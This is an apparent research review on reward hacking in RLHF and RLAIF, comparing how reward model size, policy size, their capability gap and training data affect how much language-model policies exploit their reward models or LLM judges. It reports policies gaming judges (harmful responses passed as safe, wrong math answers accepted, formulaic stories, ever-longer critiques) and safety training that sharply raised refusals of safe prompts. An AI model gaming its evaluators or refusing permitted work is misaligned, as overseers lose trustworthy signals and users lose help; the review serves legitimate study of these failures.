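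In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) used a language model to label comparisons, trained a reward model on the labels, and compared the resulting policies with ones trained on human labels. They varied the labeler's size only for summarization, where the largest version of Google's PaLM 2 agreed with human preferences 78.0% of the time, a smaller one 73.8% and the smallest 62.7%.

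Labeler size affected the policies much less than the labels. People preferred summaries from a policy trained with the largest labeler to those of the starting policy 71% of the time, compared with 68% for the smallest labeler, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). A 15-point drop in labeler accuracy therefore came with a drop of about three points in how often people preferred the trained policy, perhaps because the reward model averages out some of the labeler's mistakes.

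For harmlessness, Google used only the largest labeler, and every reward model in the study was the smallest version of PaLM 2. The study therefore doesn't directly test how model size affects harmlessness, but it is relevant to whether harmlessness is easy to optimize. Evaluators judged 64% of the starting policy's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained on Anthropic's human harmlessness comparisons and 88% for the policy trained on AI labels.

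A small reward model trained on Anthropic's data left about a quarter of responses harmful, which is well short of saturation. Since the reward models were the same size, the 12-point improvement came from the labels. Lee and colleagues also found that many pairs of responses were equally safe and hard to rank, so they asked evaluators to rate each response separately. Such pairs would also give a reward model little to learn from.

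### Judges as the only safety reward

The most recent work on this question varied the judge but not its size. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, trained 7B and 8B policies without a reward model. On harmful prompts, the main reward was 1 minus the judge's probability that the response was harmful. On other prompts, the policy lost reward for refusing. They compared two versions of Jev, a commercial judge that returns only a probability, with an open safety classifier and with different ways of turning verdicts into rewards.

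In all 20 main training runs, HarmBench attacks succeeded less often after training than before, though in one run the difference was negligible. With Jev's probability as the reward, the success rate against Llama-3.1-8B fell from 28.7% to 4.0% in one run and 15.3% in another. In 12 of the 20 runs, however, the trained policy refused more safe prompts that were designed to look dangerous. For the Qwen2.5-7B policy, these refusals rose from 17.9% to 47.8% and 76.9% in the two runs with the same reward. General helpfulness also fell. Adding a reward for helpfulness made the Llama policy more helpful than it was before training, but the Qwen policy still became somewhat less helpful.

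They also tested whether training was shifting harm into responses the judge would miss. A *confident miss* is a harmful response that the judge passes as safe with at least 93% confidence. With Jev's probability as the reward, the number of confident misses fell in all 11 runs according to their main reference judge, but they made up a larger share of the remaining harm. Turning the same probability into a yes-or-no reward made confident misses more common in both runs, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points of responses to harmful prompts. The form of the reward therefore changed how the policy exploited the same judge.

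A much more capable judge would probably not have caught the remaining harm. Two people reviewed 200 responses from late in training and agreed on final labels, which included 10 confident misses. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught at most one of the 10. But the sample is tiny, and none of the 10 had a harmful label from both reviewers at first, so the judges may have failed on cases that people also find unclear.

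A better judge made more of a difference where Jev was unsure, because it raised fewer false alarms. GPT-4o mini, a small and much older model, wrongly flagged 58.1% of the harmless responses in this group, while GPT-5.6 Sol flagged 25.8%. Nobody trained a policy with GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts, and OpenAI has not published the size of either model, so this compares capability rather than parameter count. Still, as Mu and colleagues found, the stronger judge's clearest advantage was in recognizing acceptable responses.

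## Experiments that vary policy size and reward model size separately

Mu and colleagues varied the size of the judge and kept the policy the same, and OpenAI's InstructGPT team did the reverse. Neither design can test whether exploitation depends on the gap in capability between the two models. A policy might exploit its reward model most when it is the more capable of the two, whatever their sizes. Testing this requires varying both sizes.

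### What each account predicts

A simple formula makes the disagreement easier to see:

exploitation = c + a × log(policy size) − b × log(reward model size)

Here c is a constant, a is how much a larger policy adds to exploitation, and b is how much a larger reward model removes. If only the reward model's size matters, a is zero, and if only the policy's size matters, b is zero. If only the gap matters, a and b are equal, because multiplying both sizes by ten then changes nothing. The formula is good enough to sort the experiments, though the real relationship may well have jumps, as in Beigi and colleagues' coding experiment, where hacking was rare until the policy was large enough to recognize the loopholes.

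| Change in the experiment | If reward model size governs | If policy size governs | If the gap governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger reward model, same policy | Less exploitation | No change | Less exploitation |
| Larger policy, same reward model | No change | More or less exploitation | More exploitation |
| Both larger by the same factor | Less exploitation | More or less exploitation | No change |

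In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues enlarged the reward model and kept the policy fixed. Their result rules out the account that only the policy's size matters, but it fits the other two accounts equally well.

Anthropic's red-teaming experiment trained policies of 2.7B, 13B and 52B parameters, each with a reward model of the same size. If only the ratio of the two sizes mattered, the reinforcement learning models should have been equally hard to attack at every scale, but their harmlessness scores rose with size. A size difference between policy and reward model therefore can't explain the trend, though a difference in skill could if the ability to judge responses grows faster with size than the ability to write them.

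### Seven policies trained against one reward model

Bai and colleagues trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, in two sets of runs. In one set, every policy trained against the same 52B reward model, and in the other, each trained against a reward model of its own size. These reward models had learned from one half of the researchers' comparisons. Throughout training, the researchers also scored every policy with seven reward models, again from 13M to 52B, that had learned from the other half.

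With the shared 52B reward model, each policy's score rose roughly linearly with d, the square root of the KL divergence. Policies of different sizes started at different scores but gained about the same amount per unit of d.

A simple example explains the straight line. Suppose a policy picks between a good and a bad response with equal probability, and the good one scores one point higher. Raising the good response's probability to 55% adds 0.05 points to the average score and gives a KL divergence of about 0.005 nats from the starting policy. Raising it to 60% doubles the gain to 0.10 points but quadruples the KL to about 0.020 nats. The gain is therefore proportional to the square root of KL. This holds only for small changes, and only because nobody had optimized the starting policy for the reward. If it were already at a maximum, small changes would not raise the score.

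Bai and colleagues concluded that most of their training stayed within the range of small changes. They suggested that, because the lines are parallel, a developer could train a small policy to find the slope, score a large policy before any reinforcement learning, and estimate from the two how well the large policy will end up. They also wondered whether reinforcement learning in this range teaches a policy anything new or just concentrates it on behavior it already has. The second possibility is close to Gao and colleagues' Bayesian picture.

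We would expect parallel lines if a is zero. But the straight part of the curve comes before much overoptimization has occurred, so it mainly shows that policies of different sizes benefit equally from a good reward model. It gives little information about how badly they exploit the reward model later.

In the runs Bai and colleagues use as their main example, the scores from the reward models trained on the two halves of the data agreed until about 150,000 training samples and then diverged, a sign of overoptimization. The scores diverged in every run, regardless of policy size.

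The shared reward model also wasn't equally suited to all seven policies. It was trained on comparisons of responses that came almost entirely from 52B models, so changing the policy's size also changed how closely its writing resembled the training data. Bai and colleagues found it interesting that policies more than fifty times smaller than 52B could learn from this data at all.

### Reward models as small as their policies

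Every policy size below 52B, including 13M, appears in both sets of runs, once with a reward model of the same size and once with a 52B one. Comparing the two sets therefore shows how a larger reward model affects a policy of the same size. This comparison is also the closest substitute for the combination missing from the red-teaming experiment, a 2.7B policy trained against a 52B reward model.

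The policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on the 52B reward model trained on the other half of the comparisons. Bai and colleagues concluded that larger reward models are more robust. This is probably right, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks.

The researchers plotted each policy's score after 200,000 training samples against its size, with a separate line for each of the seven reward models that did the scoring. Larger reward models gave steeper lines, meaning they separated strong policies from weak ones more widely, and the researchers took this as a further sign of robustness. However, none of the policies had trained against those seven reward models, so a steep line is evidence that a reward model can accurately tell policies apart when none of them has been optimized to exploit its errors.

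The steepness also partly reflects the reward model's confidence. Scores are log odds, so a reward model that gives the better of two responses a 75% chance of winning scores them 1.1 points apart, while one that gives it a 60% chance scores them 0.4 points apart. Accuracy and robustness are probably related, because a reward model that can hardly distinguish good answers from bad gives little reward for real improvement. But Raychev and colleagues trained reasoning judges that were more accurate than their verdict-only judges and still usually produced worse policies.

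The choice of grader is another problem. The 52B reward model that scored the policies was the same size as the one that trained the policies in the shared set, and it learned from the same kind of comparisons. If the two shared errors, a policy could exploit them and still score well. A policy that exploited a 13M reward model's errors would be less likely to score well, because a 52B grader is less likely to make the same mistakes. The comparison would then favor the larger reward model even if policies exploited both equally.

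Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive because reward models trained on the two halves of the data may share failures. Coste and colleagues' success with ensembles suggests that some errors are particular to one training run, and splitting the data should reveal those errors.

The researchers also capped replies in these runs at 32 tokens, or about 25 words, compared with 128 tokens in their other runs. The policy therefore could not raise its score by padding its answers, which is one of the most common exploits. A plain refusal fits easily into 25 words, but detailed instructions for a crime usually don't, so these runs are a poor test of harmlessness in particular.

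Other experiments with better measures of the truth also show that a larger reward model helps a fixed policy, so the direction of Bai and colleagues' result is credible, but the size of the effect is much less certain. Their formula for accuracy on helpfulness comparisons puts a 52B reward model only about six percentage points ahead of a 13M one, and a gap of that size could easily accompany either a large or a small difference in robustness.

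### When the policy is its own reward model

In one family of training methods, the policy and the reward model are the same network, so they always have the same size. These methods start from the formula in which the best policy gives each response a new probability proportional to its starting probability × e^(reward/λ). Solving for the reward gives

reward = λ × log(new probability / starting probability) + constant

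Any trained policy therefore implies a reward for every response. If training makes one response four times as probable and leaves another unchanged, the implied reward of the first is 1.39λ higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known of these methods, puts the expression for this implied reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. It needs no separate reward model, and in its basic form the policy generates no responses during training.

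In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters this way to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two similar methods, each with seven strengths of KL penalty. Their gold reward was how often GPT-4 judged a model's summary better than the one in the dataset.

The win rate again rose and then fell as KL grew. The 1B model began to overoptimize almost immediately, and under the same penalty it reached much higher KL than the larger models. The 6.9B model overoptimized less, and hardly at all with IPO, one of the three methods. Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, though a quadratic curve in d fitted them about equally well.

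Rafailov and colleagues also measured how well response length alone predicted each model's implied reward. It was a much better predictor for the 1B model than for the other two. They suggest that models with limited capacity rely on simple features of the data, which leads to errors on unfamiliar responses.

The policy and reward model were the same size in all these runs, and exploitation still fell as both grew. This contradicts the idea that only a gap in size matters. In the formula at the start of this section, b is therefore larger than a, meaning that enlarging the reward model reduces exploitation by more than any increase from enlarging the policy. These runs can't show whether a is zero, positive or negative, because the two sizes always changed together.

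The result also may not carry over fully to reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues found that runs with a loose KL limit performed best after the first quarter of the data and then got worse. A policy trained on fixed comparisons never searches for responses that its reward model overrates, so something else must cause the decline.

### Crossing two policies with several judges

In the math experiment with LLM judges, Wang used four of the judges to train both the 0.5B and the 1.5B policy, to separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the gap between judge and policy.

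Before training, Wang set a threshold for each pairing at which the judge accepted 80% of correct answers. The table shows what Wang calls the *fooled fraction*, which is the rise in wrong answers accepted divided by the largest possible rise. It is averaged over steps 101 to 150, when it had mostly leveled off.

| Policy | 1.5B Qwen judge | 3B Qwen judge | 7B Qwen judge | 3B Llama judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
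| 0.5B | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| 1.5B | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.80 |

In the Qwen columns, replacing the 1.5B judge with the 7B one lowers the fraction by 0.60 for the smaller policy and 0.55 for the larger. Tripling the policy's size changes the fraction by 0.04 or less in three of the four columns. In the remaining column, the larger policy fools its judge less.

In these experiments, the fooled fraction depended on more than the ratio between policy size and judge size. Under the 7B judge, tripling the size of the policy raised the fooled fraction by 0.04. Replacing the 7B judge with the 3B one changed the ratio by less, but raised the fooled fraction by 0.44 for the 0.5B policy and 0.24 for the 1.5B policy.

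Before training anything against the 3B judge, Wang chose two comparisons for which the accounts imply different results. One is between the 0.5B policy with its 3B judge and the 1.5B policy with its 7B judge. The 3B judge has 6.3 times as many parameters as its policy, and the 7B judge has 4.9 times as many, so under the gap account the 3B judge should resist being fooled for at least as long. But the fooled fraction reached one half after about 26 steps with the 3B judge and about 90 steps with the 7B judge, and the 3B judge was also fooled more deeply.

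The other comparison had the same result. A 1.5B judge with 3.1 times its policy's parameters lasted about 19 steps, while a 3B judge with only 2.0 times its policy's parameters lasted about 37.

One half doesn't work well as a threshold because the 7B judge's fooled fraction levels off below it. With a threshold of 0.3, the 3B judge in the first comparison still reached the threshold 2.6 times sooner. In the runs where Wang measured KL divergence, the 3B judge also reached the threshold at less than half the divergence, so the difference isn't only that one policy changes faster per step.

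### What twelve pairings cannot decide

Size is only a rough guide to a judge's skill, so Wang also measured skill directly using the *AUC*, the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Across the eight pairings in the table and four more, judges with a higher AUC tended to have a lower final fooled fraction (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14).

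The gap in skill was a worse predictor of the fooled fraction. Wang defined the gap as the log odds of the judge's AUC minus the log odds of the policy's accuracy before training. The correlation was −0.30, with an interval from −0.80 to 0.34.

The judge's own skill appears to do clearly better than the skill gap, but there is little evidence for choosing between them. The interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00, so it reaches zero. With only two policies, the skill gap is the judge's log odds minus one of two constants. AUC and the gap therefore put the seven pairings with the 0.5B policy in exactly the same order, and they also agree on the order of the five pairings with the 1.5B policy. The two measures can differ only in how they rank pairings from one group against pairings from the other.

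Adding more judges would do little except lengthen the two lists, but each additional policy would add a new constant. Larger policies would also be more informative, because neither policy tested was a strong solver. Before training, the 0.5B policy solved 33% of the held-out problems and the 1.5B policy solved 61%. Wang notes that testing two policy sizes can't rule out a threshold beyond which exploitation suddenly becomes much worse.

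The twelve pairings also aren't independent, since several share a judge and all share a policy with another pairing, so the uncertainty is wider than the intervals show. Each pairing had only two to four runs. Some of the variation in the table isn't due to size, since the 3B Llama and 3B Qwen judges gave different results with the larger policy.

Policy size had no consistent effect on speed. Under the 7B judge, the 1.5B policy reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 about twice as soon as the 0.5B policy, but there was no clear difference at 0.3. Under the 3B judge, the larger policy was slower to reach 0.3. These results suggest that *a* is close to zero within this narrow, threefold range of policy sizes.

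### Quality is a different question from exploitation

According to Wang, a 2025 version of Raychev and colleagues' study found reward model size "most decisive", even when the reward model was much larger than the policy. That would support the view that reward model size determines resistance to overoptimization. The October 2026 version more cautiously calls reward model size a major driver, and policy size has slightly more weight in its results.

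In one set of runs, Raychev and colleagues varied the size of the story-writing policy from 0.6B to 8B and kept the judge at 4B. In another, they varied the size of the judge and kept the policy at 4B. They ran each of the eight combinations with a judge that gave only a verdict and again with a judge that reasoned first.

A 4B policy trained with a 4B verdict-only judge reached a gold Elo rating of 1467, averaged over the run's best five checkpoints. Doubling the policy to 8B raised this to 1645. Keeping the 4B policy and doubling the judge raised it only to 1513, and a 14B judge raised it to 1630. In a formula fitted to all the runs, each doubling of policy size adds 176 points with verdict-only judges, and each doubling of judge size adds 136. With reasoning judges, the gains are 119 and 116.

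These ratings measure story quality, not how much the policy exploited its judge. An 8B model writes better stories than a 4B model before any reinforcement learning, so much of the 176 points may come from that initial advantage. The study is therefore good evidence that both sizes affect the final result, but much weaker evidence about which one controls exploitation.

The point at which the gold rating peaked is more informative. With a 4B reasoning judge, the 0.6B and 1.7B policies were still near their best when training ended at about step 460, while the 4B policy peaked around step 320 and the 8B policy around step 130. The gap account predicts this, because a policy twice the size of its judge would find the judge's weaknesses sooner. But the 8B policy with a 4B verdict-only judge peaked at step 450, with the highest rating of any run in the study, so a two-to-one size gap evidently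 doesn't lead to early exploitation by itself.

The gold ratings could also miss some exploitation. Raychev and colleagues found that, at its peak, the 4B policy with a 4B verdict-only judge began 94% of its stories with the same line. The 32B gold model, which had supplied the judges' training labels, still rated that policy highly. When a different and much larger model compared stories from policies with verdict-only and reasoning judges, it preferred the verdict-only ones in 42 of 80 cases, hardly better than chance.

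### Policies that are stronger than their judges

Most pairings in Wang's experiment had a judge at least as large as the policy. The gap account's most worrying prediction is about judges smaller than the policy, which is the situation developers expect to face if they use an older model to oversee the training of a newer one.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this case at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They write that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". They trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. A separate checker verified the final answers, but its results were not used in the reward.

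The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The policy began slightly below that and soon passed it. The policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the judge's reward kept rising, and the judge became steadily worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. When the researchers replaced the judge with an even weaker one, reward hacking happened faster.

Faster hacking under a weaker judge fits the gap account and the judge account equally well. Every run started from the same policy, so weakening the judge also widened the gap. The timing does not distinguish the two accounts either. The policy overtook the judge during training, but by then it had also been optimized for longer, and a policy that stayed below its judge's level might have started hacking at the same point.

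The debate part of the study is more relevant here because it reduced hacking without changing the judge. The researchers trained the same policy both to solve the problem and to criticize the solution, and the judge read both the solution and the criticism before deciding. Its judgments then stayed accurate for much longer, and the policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a policy rewarded directly for correct answers.

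The critic improves along with the policy, so debate can be seen as a way to stop the gap from widening, or as a way to give the same judge more information. Some of the delay in hacking may come from slower training, since the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and used only half of each batch to train the solver, but that alone wouldn't explain the higher peak. The benefit also depended on limiting the length of the critiques. Without limits, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every time, because the judge favored longer arguments.

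*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models the chance of successful oversight as a function of the gap between the overseer's skill rating and that of the system it oversees. The model uses the standard Elo formula, which assumes this dependence on the gap, so a good fit would not show that the gap matters more than the overseer's own skill. The model does allow the two skills to grow at different rates as AI systems become more capable, a possibility that a comparison of parameter counts leaves out.

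In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues at Meta also attribute better training results to the gap between the policy and the judge. They trained a 1.7B policy on hard mathematics problems with different LLM judges, all of which reasoned before giving a score. The policy averaged 35.2% on five sets of competition problems before this training, 38.8% after training against a 1.7B judge, and 41.9% after training against a 32B judge from the same family.

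Whitehouse and colleagues then trained the judges to grade this policy's answers. The 32B judge's accuracy rose from 70% to 81%, and the policy trained with it reached 43.4%. The 1.7B judge's accuracy stayed at about 57%, and the policy trained with it reached 37.8%, slightly lower than before. They conclude that a judge needs to be well ahead of the policy for this kind of training to work.

That may be right, but their comparison keeps the policy at 1.7B, so the 32B judge could have done better because it was a better judge. To show that the size gap explains the result, they would need to show that a larger policy gains less from the same 32B judge. A 120B judge from another family did no better than the 32B one, with 41.3%, even though the size gap was much wider. On a separate set of physics problems, the untrained 1.7B judge produced a better policy than either the untrained 32B judge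 or the 120B one.

Gao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence against the gap account. They compared two policies with 100 and 500 times as many parameters as their 12M-parameter reward model, and the larger policy did not overoptimize more. However, they note in a footnote that this contradicted other findings inside OpenAI.

Wang also paired the 1.5B policy with a smaller, 0.6B judge. The fooled fraction was 0.98, about the same as with a 1.5B judge, though it took somewhat longer to reach one half. This shows no sign of a gap effect, but there was almost no room above 0.97 for one to appear. The smaller judge was also not much weaker than the policy. It came from a newer model family and solved 58.5% of problems, compared with the policy's 61%.

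Current evidence suggests that when the reward model is at least as large as the policy, its own quality matters more than the gap between the two. There is much less evidence about policies that are clearly more capable than their reward models, and even less about harmlessness, because the recent experiments that test the gap most directly all used mathematics or stories.

### What would settle the question

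The most useful experiment would train several policy sizes against several reward model sizes in every combination, including policies much larger than their reward models. If exploitation depends only on the reward model's size, it will be the same for every policy trained against a given reward model. If it depends only on the policy's size, it will be the same for a given policy whichever reward model it trains against. If it depends only on the ratio between the two, it will be the same for a 1B policy with a 4B reward model as for a 4B policy with a 16B reward model. The experiment would need at least four policy sizes to avoid the problem that Wang ran into with two.

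Researchers would have to measure exploitation as the difference between proxy and gold reward at a given KL divergence. Final quality isn't enough, because a policy that starts out better can finish better while exploiting its reward model just as much. The runs should also continue past the peak in gold reward, and the replies should be long enough to allow padding and detailed harmful answers.

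Choosing the gold reward is the hardest part. A larger model from the same family, trained on the same comparisons, would probably bias the results toward large reward models, as in Bai and colleagues' runs. Human judgments, or a model from a different developer trained on separate comparisons, would be better. Harmlessness experiments would also need a measure of over-refusal, because otherwise a policy that refused everything would appear to resist exploitation.

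A smaller version of the experiment would be enough to test the explanations for Anthropic's 2022 result. It would use reinforcement learning to train 2.7B and 52B policies against reward models of each size, giving four models in total. The explanations' predictions differ most for the two combinations that Anthropic did not try.

The human work would be manageable. About 2,300 attacks on each model, as in 2022, would total 9,200, less than a quarter of what Ganguli and colleagues collected. If the attacks were independent, the average effect of reward model size on the workers' 0-to-4 rating scale would have a standard error of at most about 0.04 points, and in practice it would be somewhat larger. But those ratings showed no clear trend with size in 2022, so the experiment would need a second gold measure sensitive enough to detect one.

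## Whether parameters or data make a reward model hard to exploit

Most of the experiments so far varied a reward model's number of parameters, but developers can also improve a reward model by training it on more or better comparisons. In Anthropic's red-teaming experiment, the 2.7B, 13B and 52B reward models learned from the same comparisons, so any advantage the largest one had came from its size. It may have been harder to exploit because of something particular to large networks, or only because it predicted people's choices more accurately. If accuracy was the only reason, extra data would have protected a small reward model just as well.

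Whether parameters or data make a reward model hard to exploit affects what developers should spend money on. A reward model scores every response the policy generates during training, so a larger one costs more to run at every step. Developers pay for a preference comparison only once and can reuse it.

### Gao and colleagues' data experiments

Gao and colleagues trained reward models of every size on different numbers of comparisons and optimized against each one with best-of-n. With reinforcement learning, they varied the amount of data only for the 12M reward model.

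Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size learned almost nothing. A model that guesses at random has an average loss of log 2, or 0.693. Averaged across sizes, the reward models had a loss of 0.686 with 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 with 8,000. Even with 8,000, they typically gave the preferred response a probability of only 52%.

Above the threshold, every reward model improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. But larger models did not need much less data to reach the threshold. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be an artifact of their setup, because it contradicted some other findings inside OpenAI.

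They also checked whether small datasets failed only because the model got too little training. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons left the gold reward unchanged, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially, so the improvement came from more distinct comparisons rather than more training steps.

With more data, optimization reached a higher gold reward and the policy exploited the reward model less. The constants α and β varied less regularly with data than with reward model size.

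These results led the researchers to hypothesize that two reward models with the same validation loss (the average penalty on comparisons held out of training) resist optimization equally well, whatever mix of parameters and data produced that loss. On this view, size helps only by improving accuracy. They plotted each reward model's loss against the gold reward after best-of-1,000 and found what they call "some weak evidence" for the hypothesis.

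The evidence is weak partly because best-of-1,000 applies only 5.9 nats of optimization pressure. Under reinforcement learning, reward model size affected only β, whose effect grows as the policy moves further from its starting point, so two reward models that perform equally well at 5.9 nats could differ at 30. The held-out comparisons also came from the same source as the training data, so equal loss on them doesn't guarantee equal accuracy on the unfamiliar responses that an optimized policy writes.

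### Trading parameters for data

Anthropic's researchers fitted a formula to their reward models' accuracy on helpfulness comparisons, which makes it possible to work out how much data a given increase in size is worth:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

Here P is the number of parameters, D is the number of comparisons, and the logarithms are natural. Doubling the data adds about 1.0 percentage point of accuracy, and doubling the parameters adds about 0.5. Going from 2.7B to 52B parameters adds 2.1 points, which is the same gain the 2.7B model would get from four times as many comparisons. If the equal-loss hypothesis is right and accuracy is a good stand-in for loss, the 2.7B model trained on the larger dataset should be about as hard to exploit as the 52B one.

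The formula may not carry over to harmlessness. The trends were less regular when the researchers mixed in the red-teaming data, probably because those data came from a very different distribution. On OpenAI's summarization comparisons, accuracy seemed to change abruptly between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, perhaps because a 6B model had written the summaries. How much adding parameters helps, relative to adding comparisons, evidently depends on the dataset.

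A reward model's average accuracy can also hide errors on the high-scoring responses that a policy is trained to produce. When the researchers tested only pairs in which both responses scored above a cutoff, accuracy fell as they raised the cutoff. They suggest that good responses are harder to tell apart, are rare in the training data, and have more similar scores.

In one test pair, the reward models strongly preferred a fluent but wrong answer to one that admitted to not knowing. The user had asked how US presidential elections work. The preferred answer claimed that there are 270 electors in total, when there are 538, while the other suggested a web search. Both answers were unlike the reward models' training data, because people wrote them and the models had trained only on text from language models.

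More comparisons of the same kind would not necessarily correct such errors. Anthropic's staff agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time, and workers often preferred responses with broken web links. A reward model trained on ten times as many of these labels would imitate the workers more exactly, including their mistakes.

In harmlessness training, better labels have sometimes helped a great deal without any change in reward model size. This happened when Google replaced Anthropic's human labels with AI labels, and when OpenAI corrected the comparisons that had led its policy to refuse too often.

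### How M comparisons limit the gain

The equal-loss hypothesis concerns how accurate a reward model is. Aouad and colleagues asked instead how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support, whatever model learns from them. In their simplified bell-curve setting, the limit on the gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

for M comparisons and a KL divergence of K.

K limits the gain in gold reward even with a perfect reward model. Suppose a policy gives only responses from the best 1% of what the starting policy would write. Its KL divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats, and its average gold reward is 2.67 standard deviations above the starting average. Keeping only the best 0.01% doubles the KL to 9.2 nats but raises the average to just 3.96 standard deviations. Very good responses are so rare on a bell curve that each further gain requires more KL than the last. The proof bounds the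 gain by K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive number t, where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward. Minimizing this over t gives a limit of σ√(2K).

The limit from M depends on how many responses the comparisons cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and only a fraction p of those are possible answers to any particular prompt. In this setting, the data contain no information about a response that never appeared in a comparison, so it is only average in expectation. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the top response among the roughly 2pM that the data cover, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution is at most about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The limit is 2.5 standard deviations if 20 of the compared responses fit the prompt, and 3.9 if 2,000 do.

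Aouad and colleagues proved the same upper limit for noisy labels. They also constructed sets of comparisons and a proxy that come within a constant factor of it, so the limit cannot be lowered by more than that factor.

The law does not include the number of parameters. Its limit holds however the developer turns the comparisons into scores, so a larger reward model cannot get past it. This suggests that data matters more than size, but the theory leaves out two relevant factors.

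The theory largely leaves out generalization. It treats the gold rewards of different responses as independent, so learning that one answer is good gives no information about a similar answer. Real reward models learn features that apply to many responses, and larger ones probably do this better. The closest thing in the theory is p, which Aouad and colleagues describe as a stylized measure of how well comparisons carry over between prompts. If a larger reward model effectively has a higher p, size enters the law through p, and a tenfold increase in p helps as much as ten times the data.

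Overoptimization also cannot occur in the theory. The proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the data, so on average a policy earns the gold reward that the proxy predicts. Further optimization can stop helping, but it never lowers the average gold reward. Aouad and colleagues advise keeping K close to log(pM) because a looser budget risks overoptimization, but that warning is based on experiments like Gao and colleagues', not on the proof.

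### Testing the law with real reward models

Aouad and colleagues used a 70B reward model from Nvidia's Nemotron family as the gold model. They collected 600 responses from a 4B policy to each of 1,000 prompts, paired them, and used the gold model to pick the better one in each pair. They trained proxies with 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They took 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n. They also tried reweighting the responses according to the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, but did not train any policy with reinforcement learning.

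For each setting, they fitted peak gold reward as a linear function of √log M. With the 0.6B proxy and best-of-n, this fit explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward across ten dataset sizes. A linear fit in log M explained 99.0%, one in √M 80.3% and one in M 57.1%.

The experiment firmly rules out a peak that grows in proportion to the data. It's less clear that the square root belongs in the law. Statistical tests favored √log M over log M for the two larger proxies but could not separate them for the 0.6B proxy, and log M fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy.

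Either way, the benefit of more data diminishes quickly. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by a quarter, from 2.83 to 3.55, but the peak doesn't necessarily rise by the same proportion because the fitted lines don't start at zero. Regardless of where they start, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons should come by about 10,000.

The results showed no sign of the threshold Gao and colleagues saw at 2,000 comparisons, although the smallest dataset was well below that size. The newer base models may learn from less data. But the proxies made one pass over the data in batches of 600, so they were updated once on the smallest dataset and 500 times on the largest. Some of the rise could come from the extra updates. Gao and colleagues' test with repeated passes is evidence against this, but it used much older models.

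The new prompts are a deeper problem for the theory. Free-form answers to them will almost never match a response in the training comparisons, so if the theory is taken literally, p is close to zero and the policy should gain almost nothing. All the improvement that Aouad and colleagues measured therefore came from generalization, which the theory hardly describes. The law summarizes well how the peak grows with data, but its fit is weaker support for the explanation behind it.

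They fitted the law separately for each proxy size and plotted the peaks, but did not estimate how much a larger proxy raises the peak. The square-root law held at all three sizes, so diminishing returns from data are not limited to small reward models. The experiment doesn't show whether a 4B proxy trained on 10,000 comparisons beats a 0.6B proxy trained on 100,000.

### Benchmarks of finished reward models

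Public reward models differ in both size and training data, so comparing them is a rough way to see whether size dominates. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them, with 0.6B to 20B parameters, on pairs of one good response and one "hacked" response with a deliberate flaw, such as a made-up legal authority, a missing step of reasoning or an answer to a slightly different question.

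Lawyers and law students helped produce the pairs about law, policy and compliance. A language model rewrote each good answer into a hacked one of almost exactly the same length, so a reward model could not succeed or fail just by preferring longer text. The other pairs came from an existing benchmark.

The table shows how often each reward model scored the good response higher. The fourth column leaves out the 226 off-topic pairs, in which the hacked response answers a related but different prompt. The last column gives accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench, a separate benchmark whose pairs differ only subtly.

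| Reward model | Parameters | All 967 pairs | Without off-topic pairs | RM-Bench, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3) | 0.6B | 67.5% | 72.2% | 56.9% |
| InternLM2 | 1.8B | 70.0% | 75.4% | 59.6% |
| GRM (Llama 3.2) | 3B | 74.1% | 69.6% | 53.0% |
| Skywork-V2 (Llama 3.2) | 3B | 82.8% | 83.3% | 69.4% |
| RM-Mistral | 7B | 71.0% | 78.3% | 44.4% |
| FsfairX (Llama 3) | 8B | 71.8% | 77.3% | 50.5% |
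| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 8B | 84.1% | 81.6% | 54.7% |
| InternLM2 | 20B | 79.9% | 83.9% | 62.7% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't solve the problem, and the averages support this, with a 3B model and an 8B model both beating the 20B one. But they overstate the result when they write that the 20B model does worse than these two in most of the 13 categories of pairs. By their own figures, it wins six categories against each of them, loses five and ties two. Its average is lower because of the off-topic pairs, and without them it ranks first.

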